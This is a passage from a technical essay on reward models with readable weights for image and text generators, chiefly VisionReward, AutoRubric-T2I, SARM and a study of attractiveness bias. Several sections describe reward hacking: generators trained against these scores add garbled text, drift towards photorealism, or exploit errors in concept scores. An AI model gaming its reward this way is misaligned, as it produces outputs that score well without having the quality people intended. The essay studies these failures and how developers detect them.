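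When a least-squares model is fitted to the average of several ratings, its weights equal the average of the weights from fitting each rating separately. If photorealism has a weight of +0.6 for presentations, −0.6 for T-shirts and 0 for phone backgrounds, its weight for the averaged rating is 0, even though it matters a great deal for two of the three purposes. The cancellation is less exact for the yes-or-no target that Collins and colleagues used, but a small weight in their model could still hide opposite preferences.

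A later paper, *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026), gives more support to detailed feedback. It trained an image generator with rewards on seven dimensions and got better results on every measure than with coarser rewards, including the average of the seven. That average loses information contained in the seven scores, whereas the overall rating in the first experiment came directly from people and could reflect things that no attribute covered. Separate scores can be useful for training a generator even if a weighted sum of them, as in *VisionReward* (2024), does not explain what people prefer.

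## The published weights of VisionReward

VisionReward extends the design of Collins and colleagues to about sixty questions and many more images. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI posted it in December 2024, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published it in March 2026. A vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about a generated image, and a weighted sum of the answers gives the reward. Another version handles video. For nearly every question, the researchers published its weight, how closely its answers follow people's preferences, and how often the model answers it correctly.

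### From answers to a reward

The researchers divided what people might value in an image into five dimensions: match to the prompt, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion. They wrote 61 yes-or-no questions across these dimensions, such as "Is the image clear?" One question about lighting appears twice, so the table of weights has 60 rows. Trained annotators labelled 48,000 images, producing about 3 million answers with 89.29% consistency between annotators. The researchers then trained CogVLM2, a vision-language model, to reproduce these answers, using roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples for each question.

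Write $x_i$ for the answer to question $i$, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". *VisionReward* defines the reward as

$$R = \sum_i w_i x_i .$$

To fit the weights, the researchers used 44,000 pairs of images in which people had picked the better one. The pairs came from two public collections, HPDv2 and ImageRewardDB. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two images' rewards sets $P$, the predicted chance that people prefer the first. Let $y$ be 1 if they did and 0 if they preferred the second. Logistic regression then looks for the weights that minimise $L$:

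$$L = -\text{average of } \big[\,y \log P + (1-y)\log(1-P)\,\big]$$

For example, the question "Is the image not empty?" has a weight of 0.583. If two images differ only in that answer, the model gives the non-empty image a 64% chance of winning.

VisionReward is trained sequentially with hard scores, so small differences in CogVLM2's confidence can't leak into the reward. The 2024 preprint coded "no" as −1 instead of 0, so changing an answer there moves the reward by twice the question's weight. Readers therefore need to know the coding to use the weights.

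### How well it predicts preferences

The table shows how often each model agreed with people about which of two images or videos was better. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS are opaque reward models trained on preferences. VQAScore measures only how well an image matches its prompt, and VisionReward uses it for that purpose on images. MonetBench is the VisionReward researchers' own test set, and its figures leave out pairs that people rated as ties.

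| Model | HPDv2 images | MonetBench images | MonetBench videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 56.5% | 58.4% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 57.6% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 55.6% | 62.5% |
| MPS | 83.5% | 50.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 52.7% | 48.3% |
| VQAScore | 69.7% | 56.5% | 59.5% |
| VisionReward | 81.7% | 59.5% | 72.1% |

On images, VisionReward's readable weighted sum did about as well as the opaque reward models of its time. Its lead on MonetBench is small relative to the standard error, which is at least two percentage points for each figure because there are at most 500 image pairs. HPDv2 is a favourable test because it supplied more than half of the pairs used to fit the weights. The result for six-second videos is much stronger.

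VisionReward is 12 points more accurate than VQAScore on HPDv2 but only 3 points more accurate on MonetBench. These gaps give a rough idea of how much VisionReward's other questions add to prompt match. The weights on those questions therefore describe a part of the model that helps much more on HPDv2 than on MonetBench.

Accuracy on HPDv2 levelled off at 81.3% after about 4,000 training pairs. The weights may still have been changing, because weight can shift between correlated questions with little effect on predictions. The researchers published no margins of error for the weights.

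Newer reward models are trained on far more votes. The model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* used about 5 million pairs from more than 100 generators, collected between April 2025 and June 2026. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a model that writes out its reasons before it scores an image and that predicted preferences better than Gemini-2.5-Flash and nearly as well as GPT-5. But more data hasn't always brought large gains. Su and colleagues found that HPSv3, trained on 1.3 million pairs, agreed with people on 66.8% of ImageRewardDB pairs, while HPSv2 agreed on 65.7%. They did not test VisionReward, so these results don't show where it would rank today.

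### Weights and correlations

*VisionReward* lists each question's weight alongside the rank correlation between the answers to that question and human preference. Each correlation is calculated without taking the other questions into account.

| Question | Correlation with preference | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt describes? | 0.297 | 2.354 |
| Does it avoid being fragmented? | 0.288 | 0.115 |
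| Does it avoid being blurry? | 0.284 | 0.065 |
| Is it not monotonous? | 0.271 | 0.211 |
| Do the details avoid being very coarse? | 0.247 | 0 |
| Is the image not empty? | 0.205 | 0.583 |
| Are the human hands perfect? | −0.015 | 0.072 |

Prompt match and "avoids being fragmented" have almost the same correlation with preference, but one has about twenty times the weight of the other. "Avoids being very coarse" has a higher correlation than "not empty", but its weight is zero. Of the 27 questions with a weight of zero, 21 have answers that correlate positively with preference.

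These zero weights accurately describe the calculation, but they would often mislead a reader about what people prefer. All four questions about whether details are realistic have zero weight, although their correlations with people's preferences range from 0.099 to 0.177, so people in this data did tend to prefer images with realistic details.

Five other questions, marked "mask" in the table, have no weight because they serve as conditions. They ask whether the image contains a human body, a face, hands, a background, or lighting and shadow. The researchers explain that the questions about hands should apply only when the image contains hands. The presence of a person can therefore affect the reward without having a weight of its own. For example, a flawless body can add 0.167 through the three weighted questions about bodies. A landscape cannot gain this amount if skipped questions count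 as zero.

### The unit of prompt match

The weight of 2.354 is hard to compare with the others because prompt match comes from a separate method. VQAScore takes its value from the probability of a vision-language model's response, as Su and colleagues describe, so it can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The other scores jump from 0 to 1 when an answer changes. (The published formula treats every score as a yes or no, so the researchers may have converted prompt match too, but they don't mention a cut-off.)

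If prompt match enters as a probability, its weight is the effect on the reward of raising that probability from 0 to 1. Two images made from the same prompt will often differ by much less. If one scores 0.85 and the other 0.75, the difference adds 0.235 to the reward, about as much as making a completely blurry image very clear.

Adding up the weights in each dimension shows the most that it can contribute to the reward.

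| Dimension | Largest possible contribution |
|---|---|
| Prompt match | 2.354 |
| Composition | 1.266 |
| Fidelity | 0.489 |
| Quality | 0.411 |
| Safety and emotion | 0.078 |

The other four dimensions together can add 2.244, slightly less than prompt match can add alone. Nearly half of the composition total comes from "not empty". The four questions about harm add at most 0.027, so raising prompt match by 0.012 on a probability scale would make up for a seriously harmful image. This matters a great deal to a developer who plans to train a generator on the total. The low values for harm are weak evidence that people don't mind harmful images, since the weights depend on how often a training pair contained one harmful image and one harmless one.

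The printed weights can't produce some of the published results. The researchers report an average quality score of 0.550 for images from the generator SDXL before training and 0.670 afterwards, but no image can score above 0.411 with the printed quality weights. Their safety and emotion averages are slightly negative, which is impossible with non-negative weights when "no" counts as 0. Coding "no" as −1 would allow negative scores, but the quality maximum would still be 0.411. The researchers may have used different weights or rescaled the scores in those experiments. Either way, the printed weights may not fully describe the reward used to train the generator.

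### How negative weights became zero

Many of the zeros come from a rule the researchers imposed during fitting. They had written every question so that "yes" should be the good answer, and they found that the answers generally correlated positively with preference. But ordinary logistic regression gave some questions negative weights. The researchers attributed this to correlations among the answers, which can make a concept's weight negative even when the concept correlates positively with the target, as with "detailed" in the photograph example.

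VisionReward's algorithm goes through the training pairs and adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. It then sets every negative weight to zero and repeats both steps until the weights stop changing. A weight set to zero can become positive in a later pass. If each adjustment is small, the result approximates the best fit without negative weights.

In such a fit, a weight of zero means that a small positive weight would not improve the predictions, given the other weights. The unrestricted weight could have been close to zero or strongly negative, and the table doesn't show which. "Avoids being very coarse" and "Are the lighting and shadows very beautiful?" both have a weight of zero, although their correlations with preference are 0.247 and −0.055.

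The ban on negative weights also changes the weights that remain. In the photograph example, it would lower the weight on "sharp" from 0.39 to 0.30 when its correlation with "detailed" is 0.80, and from 1.13 to 0.30 when the correlation is 0.95. A positive weight in VisionReward therefore also depends on which other weights the ban held at zero.

The rule against negative weights makes practical sense, because with a negative weight on "avoids being very coarse", a generator could earn more reward by making its details coarser. Non-negative weights ensure that no "yes" lowers the reward. The researchers found that VisionReward still predicted preferences well on GenAI-Bench, a video benchmark, after they removed the negative weights. But the rule makes the weights agree with the researchers' expectations about what people like, so the absence of negative weights isn't evidence that those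 expectations are correct.

Seven questions correlate slightly negatively with preference, contrary to the assumption behind the rule. They include whether the background is beautiful and whether a face is beautiful. The correlations are close to zero, so chance or wrong answers could explain them. Six of these questions have zero weight. The other, "Are the human hands perfect?", has a weight of 0.072 despite its correlation of −0.015. This weight could be an adjustment for the answers to other questions, as a suppressor's weight is. The rule removes such adjustments only when they are negative.

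### Questions that must be read together

Many questions describe levels of the same property. For example, annotators chose one of five levels of clarity, and the researchers turned that choice into four yes-or-no questions. An image rated "very clear" also counts as clear, not blurry and not completely blurry, so all four weights are added to its score (0.051 + 0.068 + 0.065 + 0.032 = 0.216).

| Level of clarity | Weight gained at this level | Total for clarity |
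|---|---|---|
| Completely blurry | – | 0 |
| Blurry | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Ordinary | 0.065 | 0.097 |
| Clear | 0.068 | 0.165 |
| Very clear | 0.051 | 0.216 |

Each weight is the gain from moving up one level. A completely blurry image fails all four clarity questions, so it scores 0.216 lower than a very clear one. The weight for avoiding complete blur is only 0.032, the smallest of the four, so someone who read it alone might underestimate the penalty for a completely blurry image. Publishing the total for each level would describe the same model and be easier to read.

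Even with 0.216, a completely blurry image has a 45% chance of beating a very clear one if all their other answers match. In practice the other answers would hardly ever match, because a completely blurry image is also likely to have coarse details and an unclear subject.

The zero weight for "avoids being very coarse" makes more sense given that it belongs to the same set of levels as "avoids being fragmented". A fragmented image gets nothing for its details, one that is merely hard to recognise gets 0.115, and a very coarse one gets 0.132. The total then stays at 0.132 until the details are "very exquisite", which brings it to 0.142. The reward therefore penalises the worst images and hardly distinguishes among the rest. Because weights can't be negative, moving up a level never lowers the reward, and a zero weight means that moving up makes no difference.

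Questions about levels are also correlated by construction. Suppose a share $q$ of images passes the easier question and a smaller share $p$ passes the harder one. Everything that passes the harder question passes the easier one too, so the correlation between the answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}} .$$

If 90% of images avoid being fragmented and 85% avoid being very coarse, the correlation is 0.79. Correlations this strong can easily produce negative weights, so the questionnaire probably caused some of the negative weights the researchers removed.

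Adding up the levels assumes that the model's answers are consistent. CogVLM2 could call an image "very clear" but not "clear". That image would earn 0.148 for clarity, less than an image called only "clear" would earn. Such inconsistency seems rare, since the researchers measured consistency of about 98% or more in all four image dimensions they tested.

### How often the answers are right

The researchers checked the image answers against human labels on 1,209 images that they had not used for training.

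| Question | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Is the image not empty? | 99.67% | 0.583 |
| Is the main subject prominent? | 86.27% | 0.131 |
| Is the image clear? | 62.03% | 0.068 |
| Is the human body completely correct? | 61.31% | 0.082 |
| Are the human hands perfect? | 90.18% | 0.072 |
| Are the hands essentially correct? | 25.84% | 0 |
| Do the hands avoid obvious errors? | 37.98% | 0 |
| Do the hands avoid serious errors? | 77.26% | 0 |

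If the model answers "yes" to whether the body is completely correct, that answer adds 0.082 to the reward. But the answer is not reliable evidence that the body in the image is correct, because the model gets this question wrong 39% of the time.

High accuracy can also be uninformative. Nearly every test image may have contained something, and a model could then score 99.67% on "not empty" by always answering "yes". That question has the largest weight among the visual questions, but it would rarely affect which of two images scores higher, because both would usually get the same answer.

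The 26% accuracy for "essentially correct" hands is far below the 50% expected from coin flips. The model could get all four hand accuracies by calling almost all hands essentially correct but not perfect. Its accuracy would then depend only on how good the hands in the test were. It would score 90%, 26%, 38% and 77% if 10% of hands were perfect, 26% were at least essentially correct, 38% avoided obvious errors and 77% avoided serious ones. These shares rise from the hardest question to the easiest, as they must. Accuracy alone can't confirm this explanation, but if it is right, the model's answers to the hand questions carry almost no information about any particular image.

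Wrong answers also affect the fitted weights. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and a share $e$ of answers is wrong at random, the answer's correlation with preference is multiplied by $1 - 2e$. At 61% accuracy, only 22% of the original correlation remains. The regression then tends to give less weight to the question and more to related questions that CogVLM2 answers better. The low weights on hands could therefore mean that CogVLM2 judges hands badly, even if people care about them a lot.

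VisionReward's answers were still better than those of general-purpose models of the time. On a simpler test that merged neighbouring levels, it answered 81.1% of questions about image quality correctly, compared with 62.7% for GPT-4o. The researchers expected that a stronger base model, particularly one that reasons explicitly, could improve on this. Replacing the current base model, CogVLM2, would change the errors, so the weights would need refitting.

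### Training a generator on the reward

The researchers used VisionReward to train generators with direct preference optimisation. For this, a developer collects pairs of outputs for the same prompt and trains the generator to be more likely than the original to produce the better output of each pair. Ordinarily, the better output is the one with the higher total reward.

A higher total can hide a loss in one dimension. In an experiment with the video generator CogVideoX-5B, ordinary preference optimisation raised the average total from 4.303 to 4.515, while the score for prompt match fell from 1.733 to 1.697. Since the total is the sum of the dimension scores, the other dimensions must have gained a combined 0.248. The loss was visible only because VisionReward reports each dimension separately, which is an advantage over a reward model that returns a single number.

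To prevent such trade-offs, the researchers changed how they choose pairs. They first add up the reward within each dimension $k$:

$$R_k = \sum_{i \in k} w_i x_i$$

The researchers use a pair of outputs only if one output's $R_k$ is at least as high as the other's in every dimension, a method they call multi-objective preference optimisation. A video that gains 0.5 for stability but loses 0.1 for prompt match no longer counts as the better example, even though its total is higher.

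For image training, VisionReward generated eight images for each of 63,165 prompts, which gives about 1.77 million possible pairs. Of these, 760,000 (43%) met the condition. About 6% would meet it if the five dimension scores were independent and never tied, so the scores must often rise together or tie. Ties are especially likely for safety, where few questions have any weight.

This method depends less on the weights than the total does. Multiplying all the weights in one dimension by ten changes the total a lot but not which image is better in that dimension. The uncertain unit of prompt match therefore doesn't affect which pairs qualify. The weights within each dimension still matter, and questions with zero weight have no effect. With the printed weights, an image with "greatly unrealistic" details could therefore be the better example in a pair with a realistic one.

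In the video experiment, the new method raised the total to 4.573, slightly above the 4.515 from ordinary optimisation, but the score for movement fell from 0.053 to 0.042. Choosing pairs this way ensures that the chosen example is no worse than the rejected one in any dimension, but it doesn't control what the generator learns from them. For example, if two videos tie on movement and the steadier one wins, the generator may learn to make videos steadier by reducing movement. In a separate experiment with a smaller generator, movement also fell while stability improved.

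VisionReward was used both to choose the training pairs and to score the results in these experiments, so the higher totals don't establish that people would like the videos more. The image experiment includes a more independent check, PickScore, which was not used to choose the pairs. SDXL's images averaged 22.25 on PickScore before training, 22.23 after training on the total, and 22.51 after training with the new method.

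## Other reward models with readable weights, and what they leave out

VisionReward uses a list of questions that its researchers wrote by hand. Other developers have since had a language model write the list, learned the concepts from selectively acquired labels, or taken the concepts from inside a language model.

### Rules written by a model

In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) built an image reward model whose concepts are written rules. They gave the vision-language model Gemini-3-Flash pairs of images that people had voted on, and had it explain each vote and turn the explanations into general rules. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then judges whether an image satisfies each rule. Its probability of answering "yes" is the concept score for that rule, and the reward is the weighted sum of these scores.

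The researchers fitted the weights to only 256 votes, using logistic regression with an absolute-value penalty. They kept the 20 or so rules with the largest positive weights, found pairs that the weighted sum still ranked wrongly, and had Gemini write new rules from 16 of those pairs. After ten rounds, they used the list of rules that did best on separate validation pairs.

On MMRB2, a test set of 1,000 pairs judged by experts, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 58.0% when it rated each image without rules (counting ties as half right) and 62.5% with them. HPSv3, which learned from over a million votes, scored 59.4%. On HPSv3's own test set, however, HPSv3 scored 74.0% and the rules scored 63.9%. The rules therefore predict votes reasonably well given so little data.

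The weights are harder to interpret than the accuracy suggests. These are some shortened rules from a list fitted to votes from HPSv3's training data.

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Has realistic, sophisticated lighting as specified | 1.52 |
| Has a coherent subject, not a chaotic composition | 1.32 |
| Is sharp and finely detailed | 1.05 |
| Meets a minimum of technical quality and resolution | 0.84 |
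| Treats a missing setting as a worse failure than bad text | 0.61 |
| Includes all specific objects requested | 0.50 |
| Includes all primary subjects requested | 0.10 |
| Does not omit requested objects to look appealing | 0.02 |

The last three rules overlap, so an image that omits what the prompt asked for can lose up to 0.62, not 0.02. The rule about missing settings is an instruction for ranking two kinds of failure, not an attribute of an image, so it is unclear what "yes" means when Qwen3-VL-8B applies it to a single picture.

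A rule can also have a large weight but rarely affect the prediction. In a list fitted with a larger judge and votes from PickScore's training data, the second-largest weight, 1.70, goes to a rule about how glass sculptures should refract light. The judge is told to answer "yes" when a rule mentions something the prompt didn't request, so for a prompt about a dog, both images get nearly the full 1.70 and their scores on this rule cancel out. The rule about spelling requested text correctly has a weight of 0.41 in the same list, although far more prompts probably involve text than glass sculptures.

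With 256 votes, the weights are also imprecise. Even if the rules were uncorrelated and every vote were close to even, the standard error of an unpenalised weight would be about $2/(\sqrt{256}\, d)$, where $d$ is the typical difference between two images' scores on that rule. If $d$ is 0.3, the standard error is 0.42. The fourth and twelfth weights in the list from HPSv3's data differ by only 0.40, so their order means little.

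Kao and colleagues removed rules with negative weights because satisfying such a rule would lower the reward. This raised accuracy on MMRB2 from 59.2% to 60.1% in one setting and from 56.8% to 58.2% in another. The procedure they describe drops the negative weights after the fit and leaves the positive ones unchanged, whereas VisionReward refitted the rest. A positive weight can therefore include an adjustment for a rule that is no longer in the model. In the photograph example, dropping "detailed" without refitting would leave "sharp" at 0.39 instead of 0.30.

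### Attributes of text, and which labels to buy

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, applied the design to answers written by language models. Their ten concepts include helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. A second small network computes the weights from the prompt $x$, so the reward of an answer $y$ is

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x, y).$$

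Correctness could therefore have a large weight for a history question and a small one for a request for a poem. Two answers to the same prompt share weights, so the contributions still add up exactly to the difference between their scores. But no single list of weights describes the model, and a reader would need to know how the network chose the weights for each prompt.

Concept labels are expensive, since each pair of answers needs ten of them. The researchers therefore had the model choose which labels to buy, by estimating how much each would teach it. Take several versions of the model that all fit the data so far, and let $p$ be a version's predicted probability that the first answer is more helpful. With $H$ for entropy in bits, the expected information gain of that label is

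$$H(\text{average of } p) - \text{average of } H(p).$$

If one version gives 90% and another 10%, the average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each version's own entropy is 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, because the label would favour one version over the other. If both versions give 50%, the gain is zero. The model is just as uncertain, but the label wouldn't help to choose between the versions. (The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would make every gain zero or negative.)

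The experiments used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and GPT-4o supplied the concept labels. Over five runs, selecting labels by expected information gain improved concept accuracy faster than selecting them at random. Preference accuracy was about the same with either method, so here, as in image classifiers, it is a poor guide to the quality of the concept scores.

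Laguna and colleagues also computed the preferences, as a weighted sum of GPT-4o's concept labels, instead of collecting human votes. They therefore knew the true weights, just as Collins and colleagues knew the causes of their artificial target. They could have checked whether the model recovered these weights, but they report no learned weights, so the paper offers no evidence on whether reading them would explain the model's predictions.

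### Features from inside a language model

SARM, a reward model for text, needs no concept labels. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) started from a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes halfway through its layers. A sparse autoencoder learns to turn this list into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original. In the larger of the two Llama-3 models they used, the autoencoder turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any text.

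The researchers trained the autoencoder on general text, froze the part that computes the features, and discarded the language model's upper layers. They then trained the lower layers and one weight per feature on a standard collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is the weighted sum of the active features.

Only afterwards did the features get names. GPT-4o read texts that activated a feature and described what they had in common.

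| GPT-4o's name for the feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The signs of the weights look sensible, but the feature names need checking. One of the three texts shown for "ethical considerations" only invites the user to ask further questions, which is a stock closing line in chatbot answers, so the feature's positive weight might partly reward that kind of phrase. Since the lower layers kept changing while the weights were learned, training could also have put other information about preferences into a feature, as joint training does in a concept bottleneck model.

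SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models for text, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 71.8 for an opaque reward model built on a Llama model of the same size. With a layer with random starting values in place of the pretrained autoencoder, SARM's score fell to 68.4. The pretrained features help, but a model without them still does fairly well, much as image classifiers do with random concepts.

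### Which papers change a weight or a score

| Model | What has a weight | Test that changes a weight or a score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric-T2I | Written rules | Compares accuracy with and without negative weights, but changes no single rule |
| Concept bottleneck reward model | Ten attributes of an answer | Changes concept scores in one method of choosing labels, not to test explanations |
| SARM | Features of a hidden state | Rescales one weight and observes the rewards |

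Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, this raised the rewards of preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed the rewards of all other answers.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because multiplying the weight $w_i$ by $m$ changes an answer's reward by $(m-1)\,w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the feature's activation. The experiment therefore tests whether the feature is active mainly on safe answers, which helps show whether its name fits, but it adds no evidence about the weight.

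The comparison group also weakens the test because it combines rejected answers to safety prompts with answers to every other kind of prompt. If the feature responds to any answer about a dangerous topic, safe or not, the rejected safety answers would shift too, but the other answers in the group could hide that shift. Plotting the rejected safety answers separately would show whether they shift. The researchers also don't report whether the rescaled model chose the safer answer more often.

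### Attractive faces

Readable weights cover only the attributes someone chose to include. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) looked for an influence that no developer had intended. They took 100 celebrity portraits and used an image-editing network to strengthen or weaken one facial attribute at a time. They edited each portrait for 40 attributes, at four random strengths per attribute, which produced 16,000 images. They then measured how each reward model's score correlated with edit strength, using the prompt "a photo of a face".

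| Reward model | Correlation with the "attractive" edit | Rank among 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4 |

"Attractive" was not among the five strongest attributes for CLIP or an aesthetic predictor, neither of which was trained on the preference data. This suggests that the preference models learned the bias from people's votes. More detailed captions usually reduced the correlation but removed it only for ImageReward.

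The editing network learned "attractive" from labelled photographs, so the edit may also have changed age, face shape or image quality. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels in both collections they used. Editing artefacts therefore can't be the whole explanation, though more attractive people may also appear in better photographs. The correlation also doesn't show how much the reward changes with attractiveness, because a tiny but consistent change can produce a high correlation.

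All the models in this study gave a single score per image, and none had published concept weights, so the results don't show how VisionReward or AutoRubric-T2I would behave. VisionReward's question about beautiful faces has zero weight, but an attractive face could still raise the reward by changing the answers to other questions. If it changed the answers to "Is the image clear?" and "Is the main subject prominent?" from "no" to "yes", the reward would rise by 0.068 + 0.131 = 0.199, and the explanation would list this increase under clarity and prominence. An increase of that size would move the predicted preference between two equally scored images from 50% to 55%.

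Concept predictors could learn this error from their training labels. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces presented as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even when asked to judge only fidelity and quality, participants tended to rank the more attractive of two real faces higher. They rated attractiveness after ranking, so the ranking may have influenced the rating. Annotators who label images as "clear" or "realistic" may also favor attractive faces.

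A test of a concept-based reward model could use the same edits but would have to record every concept score as well as the reward. The change in each concept's contribution would show how much of the change in reward came from that concept. Researchers would also need to know whether the concepts had really changed, or only their scores. Human labels alone can't settle this, because people's judgements of quality may also depend on attractiveness. To test the clarity score, researchers could blur faces by known amounts and check whether the model gives an attractive face a higher score than an unattractive one with the same blur.

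### How a generator exploits wrong scores

A bias like this matters more when a reward guides a generator. Mannering and colleagues prompted the image generator PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise in 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The score rose, but the images moved away from the prompt. An attractiveness predictor with a scale from 0 to 1 rated the faces 0.15 before the adjustment and 0.87 after.

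In a model with readable weights, the same thing can happen through the concept scores. Write each score as $c_j = a_j + e_j$, where $a_j$ is the true value and $e_j$ the error. The reward is then

$$\sum_j w_j c_j = \sum_j w_j a_j + \sum_j w_j e_j.$$

The generator gains as much from an error as from a real improvement of the same size. Even if the weights match people's preferences perfectly, they show only how much reward each unit of error adds, not how easily the generator can cause an error.

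Suppose a developer keeps the images with the highest rewards, and the errors in the concept scores are normally distributed and independent of each other and of the true values. The reward gained from errors in concept $j$ is then proportional to $w_j^2 s_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the concept's weight and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of its error. If "sharp" has a weight of 0.5 and an error standard deviation of 0.1, this product is 0.0025. If "correct hands" has a weight of 0.2 and an error standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.01. Errors about hands therefore contribute four times as much false reward, even though "sharp" has the larger weight.

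Training can make this worse because the generator starts to produce images unlike those used to measure the concept predictor's errors. Once the hands are correct, the generator can't improve them further, but it may keep finding images that the predictor scores too highly. When VisionReward was used to train a video generator, reporting each score separately revealed a loss of movement. Separate scores can't reveal this problem, because the hand score goes up when the predictor overrates the hands.

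Kao and colleagues argue that rules reduce the risk of such reward hacking, in which an output gets a high score without having the intended quality. In their example, a generator trained on HPSv3 added a person to a picture of a chef's hat behind a snowball, and the picture still scored highly on HPSv3. The generator trained on their rules kept to the requested objects. Thirty people compared images from four versions of the generator for 20 prompts and chose the one trained on the rules 44.8% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. This is decent evidence that errors in the rule scores had not ruined the images, though 20 prompts are few. The comparison can't separate the effect of the learned weights from that of the rules, because the other rule-based version used different rules as well as equal weights.

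### A penalty for known exploits

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes what developers can do once they notice an exploit. Its reward adds three standardised parts, each with a weight of 1: a preference score learned from votes, a checklist of what the prompt requests, and a checklist of unwanted additions. When the researchers trained the generator FLUX.2 on the preference score alone, the score kept rising while the images stopped improving and then got worse.

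They trained a version on all three parts and examined 205 of its failures. In two recurring exploits, the generator added garbled text that nobody had requested and turned illustrations into cinematic photographs even when the prompt named another style. Neither exploit can be identified from the three weights, which are all 1.

The researchers then had a vision-language model check for both exploits. For the drift towards photographs, it compared each image with one that the untrained generator had made from the same prompt. If $z$ is the standardised preference score and $v$ is 1 when a check finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

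$$\bar z = z - v \max(z, 0).$$

An image with a garbled sign and a preference score of 1.5 now gets 0, while one with a score of −0.5 keeps that score. An image without an exploit gets no bonus for passing the checks, since the generator could then exploit the checks themselves to get it.

The table shows how often another model, Gemini-3.5-flash, preferred the trained generator's images to the untrained one's. The two columns are for different sources of the preference score.

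| Treatment of exploits | Researchers' own preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for passing | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Removing positive preference scores | 63.5% | 57.1% |

Removing the score worked far better than adding a bonus, but no better than using no checks. The checks seem to have improved one strength at the expense of another, since clean text accounted for 9% of wins with them and 3% without. Averaging the parameters of the two trained generators gave the best results, 66.0% and 62.6%. Voters on a public leaderboard rated the averaged generator 69 points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. Each configuration was trained only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

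The penalty also changes the effective weight of the preference score, which is 1 on most images but 0 when the score is positive and a check detects an exploit. Whether a check applies depends on the prompt, because photorealism is a fault only when someone asked for another style. Explaining a reward therefore requires the results of the checks as well as the weights.

The checks cover only exploits that people have already found. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, answers the checklists and looks for exploits, so an image that misleads it about the requested objects could also mislead it about the exploit.

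## How to test whether the weights explain a prediction

A model can pass one test of its weights and fail another, because the tests check different claims. Some check how the model calculated its output, some check which image features the output depended on, and some check what drives the true label or people's preferences.

### Refitting on resampled data

The bootstrap is a common way to check whether weights are stable. A researcher randomly samples the original training set with replacement to make a new one of the same size, in which some examples repeat and others are missing. She refits the aggregator on the new set, records the weights, and repeats the process a few hundred times. The spread of a weight across the refits estimates how much it would vary between training sets of the same kind.

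In the model of photograph ratings, the weight on "sharp" is 0.39 and the weight on "detailed" is −0.11. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error of the weight on "detailed" is about 0.05, and the weight would be negative in about 99% of refits. With 100 photographs, the standard error is 0.16, and the weight would be positive in about a quarter of refits.

The refits have to vary everything that could have turned out differently. If several images share a prompt or a patient, the researcher should draw whole prompts or patients rather than individual images. If the concept predictor was trained on the same data, it should be retrained for each refit too.

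A weight is unstable if training on another sample of photographs could easily have reversed its sign. An unstable weight still describes how the finished model calculates its predictions, because the model uses that exact weight, but it is poor evidence of what people like. A stable weight isn't necessarily good evidence of that either, since a suppressor's weight can also be stable.

A penalty can also make weights look stable across refits when the data don't determine them, as with the weights on "black wings", "black tail" and "black plumage". To detect this, the researcher has to change the penalty or the units of the scores between refits.

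Refitting on a different collection of images is a stricter test. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained an opaque scene classifier with a logistic regression that reproduced its predictions from human labels of the objects in each image. They fitted the regression separately on two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The table lists the concepts with the largest coefficients.

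| Scene | Fitted on ADE20k | Fitted on Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |

The scene classifier was the same both times, so the differences come from the images and their labels. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. These coefficients come from a model that approximates an opaque one, so a concept bottleneck model's weights might change less.

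Ramaswamy and colleagues also computed concept vectors from each collection, much as post-hoc concept bottleneck models do. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Each vector still recognised its concept well within its own collection. The weights on "chair" in two models may therefore multiply very different quantities.

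### Dropping a concept

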